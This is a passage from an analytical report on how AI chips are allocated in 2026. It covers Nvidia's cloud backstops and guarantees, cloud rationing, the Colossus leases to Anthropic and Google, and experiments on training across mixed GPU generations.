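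Nvidia's sales figures also don't show whether it favoured smaller clouds or they simply ordered more. In the quarter to October 2026, hyperscalers bought $60.1 billion of its data-centre products, 71% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises bought $47.5 billion, an increase of 195%. Calculated from these figures, the second group's share rose from about 31% to 44% in a year. Kress says hyperscalers buy capacity from neoclouds to supplement their own, so some of the second group's chips end up serving hyperscalers.

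### The AI Compute Partnership

The AI Compute Partnership, which Nvidia announced on 1 July 2026, is a better test because it set terms for particular clouds. Smaller cloud companies have to spend billions of dollars on chips and buildings, often before they have signed enough customers to satisfy a lender. Nvidia named Sharon AI and Firmus among the first participants. Sharon AI plans to install up to 40,000 GB300 chips, and Firmus is building a campus in Batam, Indonesia, for up to 170,000 Nvidia GPUs.

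The fullest account of the terms is a Wall Street Journal report from late August, which Mint republished. Together with Kress's remarks to investors, it shows how the arrangement works:

1. Nvidia promises to rent part of the new capacity itself if the cloud company cannot find other customers. A promise like this is called a backstop, and this one is a take-or-pay commitment.
2. Lenders treat the promise as guaranteed income and are more willing to finance the project. Nvidia does not make the loan.
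3. The cloud company buys the chips, and Nvidia records a normal sale.
4. Nvidia and the cloud company agree on a base hourly rate that should cover the company's costs, including staff, the data centre and the falling value of the chips.
5. When the cloud company rents chips out for more than the base rate, Nvidia receives half of the difference.
6. As other customers take up the capacity, Nvidia's commitment shrinks.

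*Nvidia offers AI startups compute now, payment later* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the clouds as sharing revenue instead of paying the full cost upfront. The clouds don't put up the full cost from their own money, but Nvidia still gets its standard revenue from the hardware.

If the base rate were $3 an hour and the market price were $5, the cloud company would keep $4 and Nvidia would receive $1. If Sharon AI rented out all 40,000 chips around the clock on these terms, Nvidia would earn about $350 million a year on top of the original sale. If the market price fell to $2.50, Nvidia would receive no share, and the cloud company would lose 50 cents an hour on each chip it rented out. Nvidia would have to pay for any capacity covered by the backstop that nobody else wanted.

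By late July Nvidia had committed $36 billion under agreements that typically last six years. At $3 to $5 an hour per chip, that is enough to rent roughly 140,000 to 230,000 chips for six years. By comparison, Amazon's cloud business alone is adding 2 million Nvidia GPUs over about two years. These agreements are therefore too small to change the overall distribution of Nvidia's chips much, but they matter a great deal to the clouds that depend on them.

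#### Whom the clouds could serve

The Journal's sources said Nvidia told some providers to rent the chips only to approved customers. Nvidia also indicated it preferred several smaller AI companies to one large tenant. Some providers objected that they should be free to choose their own customers.

Nvidia's public statements support part of this. Its announcement describes "multi-tenant" data centres for start-ups, enterprises and research organisations. Kress told investors that lenders usually want a single long-term customer for a whole site, and that the backstop lets a neocloud serve many customers instead. Nvidia also has ordinary business reasons to prefer many customers. If one of ten tenants fails, Nvidia has to cover much less capacity than if a sole tenant fails, and small customers often pay more per hour, which would increase Nvidia's share.

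Approving individual customers goes further. Under Huang's rule, Nvidia fills a cloud company's order and the cloud company decides who uses the chips. Under the reported terms, Nvidia would also help decide who uses them, and a developer that wanted the whole site would be at a disadvantage however early it asked. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that Nvidia has also limited the share of their services that cloud partners may sell to Chinese companies.

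#### The reported pause

The Journal also reported that Nvidia had paused some of the deals in mid-August, less than two months after the announcement. Some Nvidia employees had told customers that the programme might attract competition authorities' attention, but the Journal could not establish exactly why the deals were paused.

Nvidia replied that the new business model "is still in place and continues to evolve due to high demand". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia denies pausing AI cloud commitments initiative after reported partner backlash* treated this as a denial, but pointed out that it is compatible with the Journal's report. The Journal had reported only that Nvidia had put some deals on hold, not that it had abandoned the programme, and Nvidia acknowledged in its reply that the programme was changing.

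Nvidia's commitments to neoclouds fell from $36 billion in July to $32 billion in October. That could mean Nvidia signed few new deals, as it would during a pause, or that the clouds found customers for capacity it had promised to rent. In November Kress said that Nvidia was "rigorously evaluating" future commitments and guarantees as other sources of capital became available, so it may at least have become more cautious.

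Nvidia has confirmed the backstop, the revenue share and the $36 billion that the Journal reported. The claims about the 50% rate and the approval of customers come from unnamed people, some of whom may work for cloud companies that wanted better terms, and Nvidia did not mention either claim in its reply. CNA and Tom's Hardware relied on the Journal for their stories, so they do not confirm it independently. It is reasonable to believe that Nvidia sought some control over who used the chips, but how strictly it insisted and how many providers it asked are much less certain.

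### How credit steers chips: Lambda, Anthropic and OpenAI

A deal from the end of August shows how Nvidia's credit can decide where chips go without any change to the queue. Anthropic agreed to pay the neocloud Lambda about $35 billion over six years, according to Kitson (2026), in *Anthropic signs $35bn computing deal with start-up backed by Nvidia*. Part of the arrangement comes from a Wall Street Journal report that Kitson cites:

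- Hut 8, a company that mines bitcoin and builds data centres, is building the site in Texas.
- Nvidia leases the data centre from Hut 8.
- Lambda pays Nvidia an undisclosed amount for access to it.
- Anthropic pays Lambda for the computing capacity.

Nvidia has also invested in both Lambda and Anthropic.

The lease is the important step because a company that builds a data centre, and its lenders, will want a tenant that can pay the rent for many years. Lambda is a young company and Anthropic's bonds are rated below investment grade, while Nvidia earned $65.3 billion in a single quarter. Once Nvidia has signed the lease, Lambda has a building for its chips. A rival neocloud that ordered on the same day but could not get a building would lose its turn under Huang's readiness condition.

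This is almost certainly the $34.9 billion part of the Lambda contract that, according to Anthropic's filing, depends on Lambda leasing a building in time. Several weeks before the filing, AFP's anonymous source valued the deal at $35 billion, and the same report put the Nscale agreement at $45 billion, close to the maximum in the filing. The accuracy of both figures is a reason to trust anonymous sources on amounts and dates, which are written in a contract that the source may have seen. It is weaker evidence for their accounts of why a company acted as it did.

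The Lambda lease seems to be part of a wider practice. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia financial results for Q226 FY27* (2026) quotes written comments on the quarter to July, in which Kress said that Nvidia had signed data-centre leases of about 15 years and expected to pass them on to other companies. Nvidia had also guaranteed up to $3.5 billion of rent and related obligations for certain AI clouds in case they defaulted.

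Nvidia's support for OpenAI is far larger. OpenAI plans to lease 4.25 gigawatts of capacity on an Ohio campus owned by SB Energy, a SoftBank-backed company. Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for the project, and the campus will host only Nvidia's computing equipment. Nvidia had already scaled back an earlier version of the plan because it worried about how investors would react, according to the Journal. The guarantees take effect one building at a time, and by late October Nvidia had not had to pay anything.

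That project makes up 89% of the $118 billion that Nvidia could owe under all its guarantees. Kress also announced "selective" credit support for nearly 2 gigawatts at another frontier developer, which she did not name. So Nvidia does support more than one developer, as Huang says, but by very different amounts. OpenAI may have asked for or needed more. Either way, the guarantees affect allocation, because a developer that has one can prepare a site it could not have financed on its own and then order the chips to fill it.

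Kress expects developers that rely on Nvidia's balance sheet to account for roughly a quarter of its business next year. She argues that the risk is limited because Nvidia could move the chips to other customers if a developer failed. That is plausible during a shortage, but if demand for AI fell generally, several developers might fail at once and fewer customers would be available to take their chips.

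Nvidia wants other investors to provide more of this credit. In August it announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors over time. If that succeeds, banks and investment firms will have more say over which developers can afford chips, and Nvidia will have somewhat less.

Like Nvidia, Broadcom lends its credit, providing guarantees for Anthropic's TPUs. A developer without an investment-grade rating may therefore choose between chips partly based on which supplier will support its borrowing.

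### How cloud companies ration capacity

Cloud companies face the same problem further down the supply chain, and they often compete with the customers they turn away. In March 2026, for example, Google refused to sell Meta all the Gemini capacity it wanted. Meta had been using Gemini for content moderation and scam detection, according to AI Central. The shortfall disrupted several internal projects, and Meta told employees to use fewer tokens. It then moved moderation and safety work to its own model, Muse Spark.

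Google had a motive to limit capacity for Meta, a competitor, but it was clearly short of capacity itself. AI Central reports that Google pays SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 Nvidia GPUs to supply Gemini Enterprise, its service for businesses. That is about $11.50 per chip-hour, while the Journal reports typical rents of a few dollars. The price may include other services, but a company with spare capacity would be unlikely to pay it. Google also tightened the limits on its own Gemini subscribers, and its backlog of signed cloud contracts roughly doubled to about $460 billion, so it already owed a great deal of capacity to other customers when Meta asked for more.

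Microsoft's Azure reportedly sorts its customers into tiers and sets a minimum size for Blackwell orders. Renting whole 72-chip Blackwell racks to a few customers is simpler than dividing them among many, but a minimum order can exclude small customers even if that isn't its purpose. A start-up that needs 16 chips then has to find a smaller provider, accept an older chip or commit to more capacity than it can use.

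#### Amazon's early purchases

Amazon has begun paying for Nvidia GB300 racks before it can install them, according to TechRadar's *Is the GPU stock crisis down to real shortages*, which summarises a Business Insider report from autumn 2026. Under the new process, called "Early Rack Receipt", Amazon keeps the racks in warehouses until a data centre has enough electricity. It used to pay for a rack when it was installed.

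One internal email cited about $5 billion of racks in August 2026, and another mentioned $3 billion more each month for the foreseeable future. One team at Amazon's cloud business had no "clear forecasted path" for installing the racks. For scale, Nvidia's sales to all hyperscalers averaged about $20 billion a month in that quarter.

Business Insider's explanation is that Amazon has to compete harder with rivals for Nvidia's chips and other components. If Amazon refused racks until its buildings had power, Nvidia could offer them to someone else. Huang said in April that Nvidia might pass over a customer whose data centre was not ready. Storing racks in warehouses would let Amazon accept them when its turn came, even if its buildings did not yet have power.

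The technology commentator Ed Zitron instead thinks Nvidia is making large customers order more than they need by threatening their future allocation. He calls this "channel stuffing", which means pushing surplus stock on to buyers to record sales early. TechRadar advises considerable caution about Business Insider's report and even more about Zitron's theory.

The available facts favour Business Insider's explanation. A supplier trying to clear surplus stock usually has to offer generous terms, such as a later payment date, but Amazon is paying earlier than before. Kress did say in August that some investment-grade customers had received longer to pay for large purchases, but she did not name them, and the purchases were for delivery over several quarters. Amazon also agreed that month to take 2 million more GPUs, whereas a customer with too many chips would be more likely to cut its orders.

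But Zitron is right that a buyer that fears losing its place may order more than it can use, and Nvidia benefits from that fear whether or not it encourages it. The racks in Amazon's warehouses are also evidence against Huang's account. If Nvidia had applied the readiness condition strictly, it would have sent them to customers with power available. Either Nvidia did not know that Amazon could not install the racks, or it did not treat this as a reason to delay them.

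The purchases also affect how to interpret claims about the shortage. Kress told investors in August that Nvidia's computing capacity was "fully utilized across every cloud we serve". That can be true of every chip that is switched on while billions of dollars' worth of others sit in storage.

### What start-ups report

Start-ups usually buy too little to negotiate with Nvidia directly, so they depend on what clouds are willing to rent them. In its July announcement, Nvidia said that emerging AI companies had limited access to expensive infrastructure, and that even long-term commitments had not been enough to obtain financing. Nvidia was introducing a product to solve this problem, so it had an interest in describing the problem as a lack of credit.

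Lack of money only partly explains why start-ups struggle to get chips. Kress told investors that venture capital funding for AI exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026 and that companies spend roughly 70% of such funding on computing. Much of that funding probably went to a few very large developers, but many start-ups can still afford the hourly price of a chip. They have more trouble promising a cloud company five years of payments, because they may not last that long. In a shortage, the cloud company can rent the chips to a customer who will make that promise.

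Surveys of start-ups can show what kinds of problems the chip shortage causes, but not how many companies have them. When an investor such as the venture capital firm General Catalyst sends out a questionnaire, companies choose whether to answer, and a founder who cannot get chips has more reason to reply than one who can.

Queues are another uncertain measure of demand, because a start-up desperate for capacity will ask several providers for the same chips and cancel the other requests when one agrees. Lightning AI, which runs a cloud platform for AI developers, reportedly had requests for about 400,000 chips while it managed about 40,000. If every customer in the queue had asked five providers for the same chips, Lightning AI's share of the real demand would be about 80,000 chips, still twice the number it managed.

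## Cases where developers took older chips or refused them

A developer that secures capacity must also choose which chip generation to accept. A newer generation does more work with the same electricity, but it may arrive late or be unreliable at first. OpenAI reportedly asked for older chips in Phoenix in January 2025, but turned down an expansion in Abilene in March 2026, partly because the chips there would have been too old. In May 2026, Anthropic began renting a mix of generations from SpaceX, which develops a rival model.

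### Phoenix: Hopper instead of Blackwell

Microsoft planned to install about 700 GB200 racks, with at least 50,000 Blackwell chips, at a data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. When the racks ran late, OpenAI asked Microsoft for older Hopper chips instead, according to the technology news site The Information, as summarised for Reuters by Bajwa in *Nvidia's biggest customers delaying orders of latest AI racks, The Information reports*.

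The first Blackwell racks overheated, and the connections between their chips had faults. According to Epoch AI, the 72 chips in a rack draw about 130 kilowatts, as much as 13 servers with eight H100s each. The chips can work as one machine only if the connections between them work. Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon's cloud business had each ordered Blackwell racks worth $10 billion or more, and all four cut some of their orders. Some customers decided to wait for a later version of the rack, while others planned to buy older chips.

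Whether older chips are the better choice depends on the length of the delay. Epoch AI's power figures imply that 50,000 GB200 chips need about 104 megawatts, which would also run about 72,000 Hopper chips. The Blackwell fleet would provide 125,000 H100-equivalents and the Hopper fleet 72,000. If Hopper starts at once and Blackwell starts *d* months late, Blackwell catches up in total work done after:

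*T = d × 125 ÷ (125 − 72) ≈ 2.4d*

With a six-month delay, Hopper stays ahead for about 14 months. The calculation assumes that Microsoft could get 72,000 Hopper chips immediately, which may overstate Hopper's lead. It also assumes that the Blackwell racks work perfectly once they start, which certainly understates it.

The account of OpenAI's request comes only from The Information. TrendForce's *NVIDIA GB200 Racks Reportedly Overheat, Major Clients Cut Orders* (2025) repeats the Reuters story. Nvidia and Amazon declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond to Reuters. Huang had denied earlier reports that a 72-chip server overheated during initial testing. Neither Reuters nor TrendForce reported whether Microsoft agreed to OpenAI's request or, if so, how many Hopper chips it supplied.

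Later evidence makes the report more credible. In early 2025 Huang told analysts that the move to Blackwell was "challenging" for customers because the chassis, hardware and power delivery all had to change. About a year later, two Nvidia employees and a Meta employee told The Information that OpenAI, Meta and their cloud providers had struggled to run Blackwell reliably for much of 2025. Customers had usually put earlier Nvidia chips to work within a few weeks of receiving them.

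Nvidia reportedly revised the rack design several times, starting before the Phoenix story appeared, and in mid-2025 it began shipping the upgraded GB300. Some of the largest customers still didn't use Blackwell at scale until around the start of 2026. If the effective delay was close to a year, Hopper chips in the example above would have stayed ahead for more than two years. The actual delay was probably shorter, since customers got some work out of the early racks.

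### Abilene: no more Blackwell

OpenAI still wanted Blackwell chips after Phoenix. In Abilene, Texas, Oracle leased eight buildings for OpenAI, with room for about 400,000 of the chips and a planned power capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. The site was the first in Stargate, the data-centre programme that OpenAI leads with Oracle and the Japanese investment company SoftBank.

Oracle wanted OpenAI to take six more buildings at their flagship data centre in Texas. The companies decided against it in March 2026, when only two of the original eight buildings were complete, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas*, which summarises a Bloomberg report. The extra electricity would not be available for at least a year, and OpenAI planned to install Rubin chips at a different data centre.

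Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Walking Away From Expanding Its Stargate Data Center With Oracle* (2026) quotes a similar account that a person familiar with the matter gave CNBC. According to that person, OpenAI hoped to have more of Nvidia's next-generation chips, in bigger clusters elsewhere, by the time Abilene had power.

In Phoenix, the main advantage of older chips was that OpenAI could expect them to arrive sooner than newer ones. They had lost that advantage in Abilene, where Blackwell chips could not have started work before about March 2027 and Nvidia planned to ship its newer Rubin chips from the second half of 2026.

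Siegler's *Microsoft Steals a Stargate* cites a follow-up by The Information, which reported that the expansion was earmarked for Blackwell chips and that OpenAI preferred a site with only Rubin. Oracle might have put Rubin chips in the new buildings, or OpenAI might have used both generations on one campus. But Siegler, a technology commentator, says changing the plan is hard. Nvidia alters its systems considerably between generations, so a builder needs to know which one the building is for. Builders also use the chips as collateral for loans, so they have to choose a generation well before they can install it.

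#### What the companies said

Oracle called the reports "false and incorrect" in a post on X, but it said only that existing projects were on track and did not address the expansion. Sachin Katti, who manages computing capacity at OpenAI, confirmed that the company had considered expanding the site but "ultimately chose to put that additional capacity in other locations". He did not mention chip generations, so that part of the explanation still depends on unnamed people.

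OpenAI may also have wanted to limit its spending. Katti's statement that OpenAI was developing more than half a dozen other sites counts against this, though a company can add capacity and still welcome a reason to drop its least attractive project. Oracle had more to lose because, according to CNBC, it had secured the site, ordered hardware and spent billions of dollars on construction and staff, expecting to expand.

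Nvidia then tried to interest Meta in the empty space, and by 24 March Siegler understood that Microsoft had taken it. Siegler recounts that Musk had earlier wanted the original Abilene site for his AI company, xAI, but left when construction fell behind schedule. Microsoft then stepped in on OpenAI's behalf. A site that will be ready too late for one developer can still suit a company with a longer schedule or more varied customers. Microsoft, for example, can rent older chips to cloud customers who don't need a frontier training cluster.

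### Colossus: SpaceX as landlord

After leaving Abilene, Musk built his own data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. SpaceX, his rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and took over its data centres and Grok models. SpaceX's *S-1/A#1*, an amended share-sale prospectus, calls the original Memphis data centre Colossus. Colossus II consists of other data centres in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi. The first cluster at Colossus took 122 days to bring online and the first at Colossus II took 91, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). SpaceX compares these times with about two years for an ordinary 100-megawatt project.

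On 6 May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all the capacity at Colossus, and it expected more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and 300 megawatts within the month (Ji, *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*). Two weeks later SpaceX disclosed that Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agreements covered both Colossus and Colossus II, where SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5. Either side could end them on 90 days' notice.

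Anthropic needed the capacity quickly because its customers had been running into usage limits and some were moving to Codex, OpenAI's coding product. After the deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on its own coding product, Claude Code, and raised other limits, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. Anthropic usually reserves capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so a supplier that could deliver within weeks was valuable whatever the age of its chips.

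#### Why SpaceX rented out its chips

SpaceX's AI business had an operating loss of $2.47 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Anthropic's full payments come to $3.75 billion a quarter, so the money alone would be reason enough for SpaceX to provide the capacity. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes that capacity as unused.

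*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises a less flattering reason for the rental, which Bloomberg found. SpaceX's own teams had trouble using Colossus for Grok because signals took too long to travel between it and two other campuses more than 10 miles away, its network was ageing, and it contained several generations of Nvidia chips. SpaceX's newer sites use only Blackwell chips.

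The two explanations fit together, since capacity that is hard to use tends to go unused. The faults would also matter less to Anthropic if it used the site mainly for inference, because customers' requests can run separately on small groups of chips.

SpaceX rented out new chips as well as old ones. On 20 May Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that his company would be adding GB200 capacity at Colossus II throughout June. The investment newsletter robonomics estimates in *SpaceX* that SpaceX had rented out roughly 40% of Colossus II by the time it signed its next big customer, Google.

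#### What Anthropic and Google pay per chip

On 5 June, Google signed its lease with SpaceX for 110,000 chips at $920 million a month. Google will pay the full fee from October 2026 to June 2029. It described the lease as bridge capacity, according to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*.

To compare the two leases, the monthly payment has to be divided by the number of chips and by 730, the average number of hours in a month. For Google this gives:

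$920 million ÷ (110,000 × 730) = $11.46 an hour

Anthropic's hourly price per GPU depends on which chips are counted. Dividing $1.25 billion by the 220,000 GPUs in Anthropic's announcement gives about $7.80 an hour, but that count covers only Colossus, while the payment covers both sites. In June, SpaceX revised its prospectus to give a total of about 325,000 GPUs for both sites, which lowers the price to about $5.30.

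The chips also differ. SpaceX said Colossus contained H100s, H200s and GB200s, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*, but did not say how many of each. The newsletter robonomics assumes 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200s. Based on Epoch AI's power figures, servers with that mix would draw about 310 megawatts. That is close to the capacity Anthropic announced, so the assumption is plausible. If it is correct, the remaining 95,000 of the 325,000 chips would be Blackwells at Colossus II.

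With that mix, Anthropic's chips equal about 512,000 H100-equivalents. Google's would equal 275,000 if they are all Blackwells, which robonomics thinks is likely because Colossus II contains mainly GB200s and GB300s.

| Lease | Chips counted | Price per chip-hour | Price per H100-equivalent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, counting Colossus only | 220,000 | $7.78 | Not comparable, because the payment covers more chips |
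| Anthropic, counting both sites | 325,000 | $5.27 | About $3.34 |
| Google | 110,000 | $11.46 | About $4.58 |

Google's price per chip is more than twice Anthropic's, but its price for the same computing power is only about 37% higher, so much of the gap comes from the older chips in Anthropic's mixture. Anthropic may have received a discount for renting three times as many chips, or SpaceX may have charged more once it had fewer left. Both payments cover general-purpose processors and other equipment, in unknown proportions. Google also reportedly owns about 6% of SpaceX, so the two may not have negotiated at arm's length.

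A third tenant, the American start-up Reflection AI, agreed to pay $150 million a month from July 2026 through 2029, or $6.3 billion in all (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). It is renting GB300s, according to robonomics. At Google's hourly price, the monthly payment would cover about 18,000 chips, though SpaceX has not disclosed the number. So a smaller developer could get newer chips than most of those at Colossus.

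#### How the Anthropic lease grew

SpaceX changed the terms of the Anthropic lease several times in 2026.

| Published | Monthly payment at full capacity | Earliest notice | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| May, SpaceX's prospectus | $1.25 billion | Any time | 90 days later |
| June, SpaceX's revised prospectus | $1.25 billion | After three months | About November 2026 |
| October, Anthropic's prospectus | About $3.1 billion | January and March 2027, under separate agreements | Between April and June 2027 |

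Anthropic's maximum spending rose too, from roughly $45 billion in May to $84.5 billion in its September draft and $120.5 billion in October. It will pay the full $3.1 billion only when SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expects in December 2026.

Neither company has published the number or type of chips in the larger deal. At June's average price, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000 chips, slightly more than robonomics' estimate for both sites together at that time, and at Google's price it would rent about 370,000. SpaceX has probably added chips, raised its average price or both.

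Musk said that the short term was SpaceX's idea because it "might need the compute back" (Malik, 2026, *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*). SpaceX also used the exit clause in a legal argument. When the Securities and Exchange Commission asked in late May whether SpaceX should publish the contracts, SpaceX replied that it did not depend on Anthropic, since either side could leave and it could easily find other customers for the chips in a shortage (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*). Both amendments have since moved the earliest exit later, so SpaceX does not seem to have needed its chips back urgently.

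The clause protects Anthropic too. From spring 2027 it can stop using SpaceX's older chips after 90 days, which its five-year Broadcom leases do not allow. Sridhar Tayur, a professor of operations management at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that customers might use the clause to leave if cheaper capacity became available.

Some investors already expect that. According to an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and analysts, which circulated on X in November, the SpaceX contract would not continue past mid-2027 (Infobae, *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo*, 2026). Musk replied that SpaceX would be willing to take the capacity back but expected the opposite. Nobody has reported a cancellation notice.

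### When the newer generation is late

Developers that wait for a new generation of chips depend on its maker's schedule. Nvidia reportedly planned to make more Blackwell chips in 2026 when the high-bandwidth memory for their successor, Rubin, ran late. Rubin needs HBM4, while Blackwell uses the previous type of memory, so a delay in HBM4 need not delay Blackwell. TSMC also makes the two processors on different processes. Nvidia could therefore keep using its packaging capacity for Blackwell.

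For a buyer, such a change has the same effect as the Phoenix delay, because Blackwell becomes the chip available now. It also makes OpenAI's decision in Abilene look riskier, since OpenAI was relying on Rubin to arrive elsewhere at about the time Abilene would have had power. But the delay seems to have been limited. Tom's Hardware reported that Rubin brought in $20 billion in Nvidia's quarter ending in October 2026.

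### Reasons for taking or refusing older chips

Delivery date is the best-supported reason for these decisions. It explains why OpenAI wanted Hopper in Phoenix but had no use for more Blackwell in Abilene, and why Anthropic accepted a mixture of generations in Memphis. In each case the developer seems to have compared what it could run by a certain date, and the age of the chips mattered mostly because it affected that.

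The timing of electricity supply also mattered. Abilene lost the expansion because its power would come late. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is known to have chosen a chip generation because of how much computing power it provides per megawatt, although engineers have good reason to care about that.

Reliability mattered in Phoenix, and later accounts from inside Nvidia and Meta support this. It is a temporary reason to choose older chips, since Blackwell was working at scale about a year later. Rubin could have similar problems, but Phoenix is only one example, and Nvidia may have learned from it.

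Reports by The Information on OpenAI and by Bloomberg on SpaceX both point to a preference for uniform clusters. They cover different companies and sites, so a shared mistake is less likely. Both companies were planning large clusters, and Anthropic's lease suggests that a mixture is more acceptable for serving customers.

Price is the least supported explanation for taking older chips. Anthropic paid less than Google did for each unit of computing power, but no one involved has said that Anthropic took older chips because they were cheaper. It paid to get computing power quickly, and the older chips happened to be ready.

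These three cases cannot show how often developers make such choices. Journalists report cancelled expansions and billion-dollar leases, but they are unlikely to report that a developer accepted H200s in place of B200s. OpenAI is the developer in two of the cases, all three involve Nvidia chips in the United States, and all took place during a shortage. They are weak evidence about choices between generations of TPU or Trainium, or about what a developer would do if it could have any chip it wanted next month.

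It is also unclear whether these choices were good ones. OpenAI has not disclosed what it ran on the Phoenix chips, or whether avoiding Blackwell helped it finish any model sooner. The clearest reported benefit of taking older chips is Anthropic's higher usage limits, though Blackwell chips at Colossus II may account for part of the increase.

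## Engineering tests: what older chips can and cannot do

How much a developer loses by taking older chips, as OpenAI reportedly tried to do in Phoenix, depends on the work it gives them. Older chips do best when they work separately from newer ones or when software divides the work according to each chip's speed. Engineers have tested both arrangements, usually on far fewer chips than a frontier developer uses.

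### Training on mixed generations

A model learns in steps. In each step, the chips divide a batch of examples among themselves, and each chip calculates how the model's numbers should change to fit its examples better. The chips then average these corrections so they all begin the next step with the same model. In this method, called synchronous training, no chip can start a new step until the slowest one has finished.

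Suppose a cluster has 500 chips of speed 1 and 500 of speed 2.5, which is roughly the ratio between an H100 and a GB200 chip in peak arithmetic. If every chip gets an equal share of the work, the fast chips finish in 40% of the time and then wait. The whole cluster runs at a mean speed of 1.0 per chip. If each chip's share matches its speed, they all finish together and the mean speed is:

*(1 + 2.5) ÷ 2 = 1.75*

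The 500 fast chips alone would do 1,250 units of work in the time the mixed cluster does 1,000 with equal shares or 1,750 with shares matched to chip speed. Adding the older chips therefore reduces output by 20% with equal shares and raises it by 40% with matched shares. With equal shares, a cluster like this gains from its older chips only if they make up more than 60% of the total.

Clusters of identical chips also have slow chips, called stragglers, because of problems such as faults or network congestion. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) examined real training jobs and found that stragglers slowed 42.5% of them by at least 10%.

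### Why matched shares are hard to achieve

Training software can give faster chips more work in two main ways. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a copy of the model, and a faster group can process more examples. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds a few of the model's layers and passes its results to the next group. A faster group can hold more layers.

Giving a chip more layers uses more of its memory, and faster chips don't always have more memory. *Zorse* (Guo, Daudjee and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two old Nvidia chips, the V100 and the T4. They have the same amount of memory, but the V100 is more than three times as fast, so it runs out of memory before it has enough layers to match its speed.

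This should be less of a problem with Hopper and Blackwell. A B300 has 3.6 times the memory of an H100 and about 2.5 times its peak arithmetic speed, so it has enough memory for a share of the work matched to its speed. It has only about twice the memory of an H200, which is slightly too little for a matched share.

Layers are also large units of work to move between groups. If a model's 40 layers are split evenly over eight groups, each group has five, so moving one layer changes a group's work by 20%.

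The links between chips are another limit. Older and newer chips usually sit in different servers, and the links between servers are much slower than those inside one. Some ways of dividing a model, such as splitting a single layer across several chips, require the chips to exchange data constantly and work well only over very fast links.

The software then has to choose among a huge number of possible layouts. *Tangram* (Tao, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that for a 40-layer model on 512 chips, using a second type of chip multiplies that number by about 10 trillion. To keep the search manageable, programs that plan for mixed clusters often leave out useful techniques.

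#### What the training experiments found

*ETH* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how badly earlier software balanced work across two versions of Huawei's Ascend 910B chip, one about 20% faster than the other but with the same memory. With a small model, the slowest chip took about 1.3 times as long as the fastest. With a 175-billion-parameter model, it took up to 1.92 times as long, and up to 32% of the computing power sat idle. With the memory limit removed from the calculation, the slowest chip took 1.09 to 1.13 times as long, so memory caused most of the imbalance.

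Their own system, ETH, mainly adjusts how many examples each chip gets, rather than how many layers. A chip works through its examples in small groups, so a larger share takes more time but no more memory. On clusters of up to 1,024 Ascend chips, ETH trained 1.2 to 2 times as fast as two earlier programs, Metis and HexiScale. On a mixture of Nvidia A100s and RTX 3090s, a chip made for gaming computers, it was 1.4 to 1.95 times as fast. Mixing chips did not harm the model, since the error over 2,000 training steps differed by only about 0.1% between methods.

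These gains partly reflect how poor the earlier programs were. The two Ascend chips with equal memory have peak speeds of 376 and 313 trillion operations a second, so splitting work equally between them would waste only about 9% of the cluster's arithmetic capacity. ETH beat Metis by 20% to 40% on that cluster, so it must have done more than exploit the speed difference. It probably also avoided Metis's memory problems.

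Tao and colleagues tested a more familiar pair of generations, with eight A100s and eight H100s. Their system, Tangram, groups identical chips into "islands", plans each island separately and joins them into one pipeline. Compared with an equal split, it cut the time per training step from 34 to 23 seconds for the Mixtral model, but only from 18 to 16 seconds for Qwen3.

An A100 has only 0.32 times the peak arithmetic speed of an H100, so matching each chip's share of the work to its speed should in theory have doubled the speed of an equal split. By the same measure, the eight H100s alone would have been about 1.6 times as fast as all 16 chips with an equal split. The A100s may therefore have added very little, although peak arithmetic speed probably overstates the H100's lead. The order of the chips also mattered. The Mixtral step took 54 seconds with the A100s at the front of the pipeline,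 where a chip has to store more intermediate results.

In another experiment, four A100s took 32 seconds for a training step. Adding eight V100s, from an earlier generation, cut this to 20 seconds. Adding four more V100s with half the memory made no difference because the links between the servers were too slow, and Tangram left those four chips out of its plan.

Guo and colleagues report up to three times the throughput of earlier systems on three mixed clusters, for models of up to 65 billion parameters.

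Together, these experiments are good evidence that older chips can help a university or small company that has to combine the chips it owns. They are much weaker evidence about frontier training. The largest cluster tested had 1,024 chips, while Colossus had more than 220,000, and SpaceX reportedly had trouble training on Colossus partly because it contained several generations of chips.

A large developer can avoid most of these difficulties by giving each chip generation its own jobs. It might train its largest model on Blackwell chips and use Hopper chips for smaller experiments, fine-tuning and inference. The older chips are still slower, but they don't delay work on the newer ones.

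### Splitting inference between generations

Inference has two phases that place different demands on a chip. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once. In decode, it generates the answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip must read the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) from memory again.

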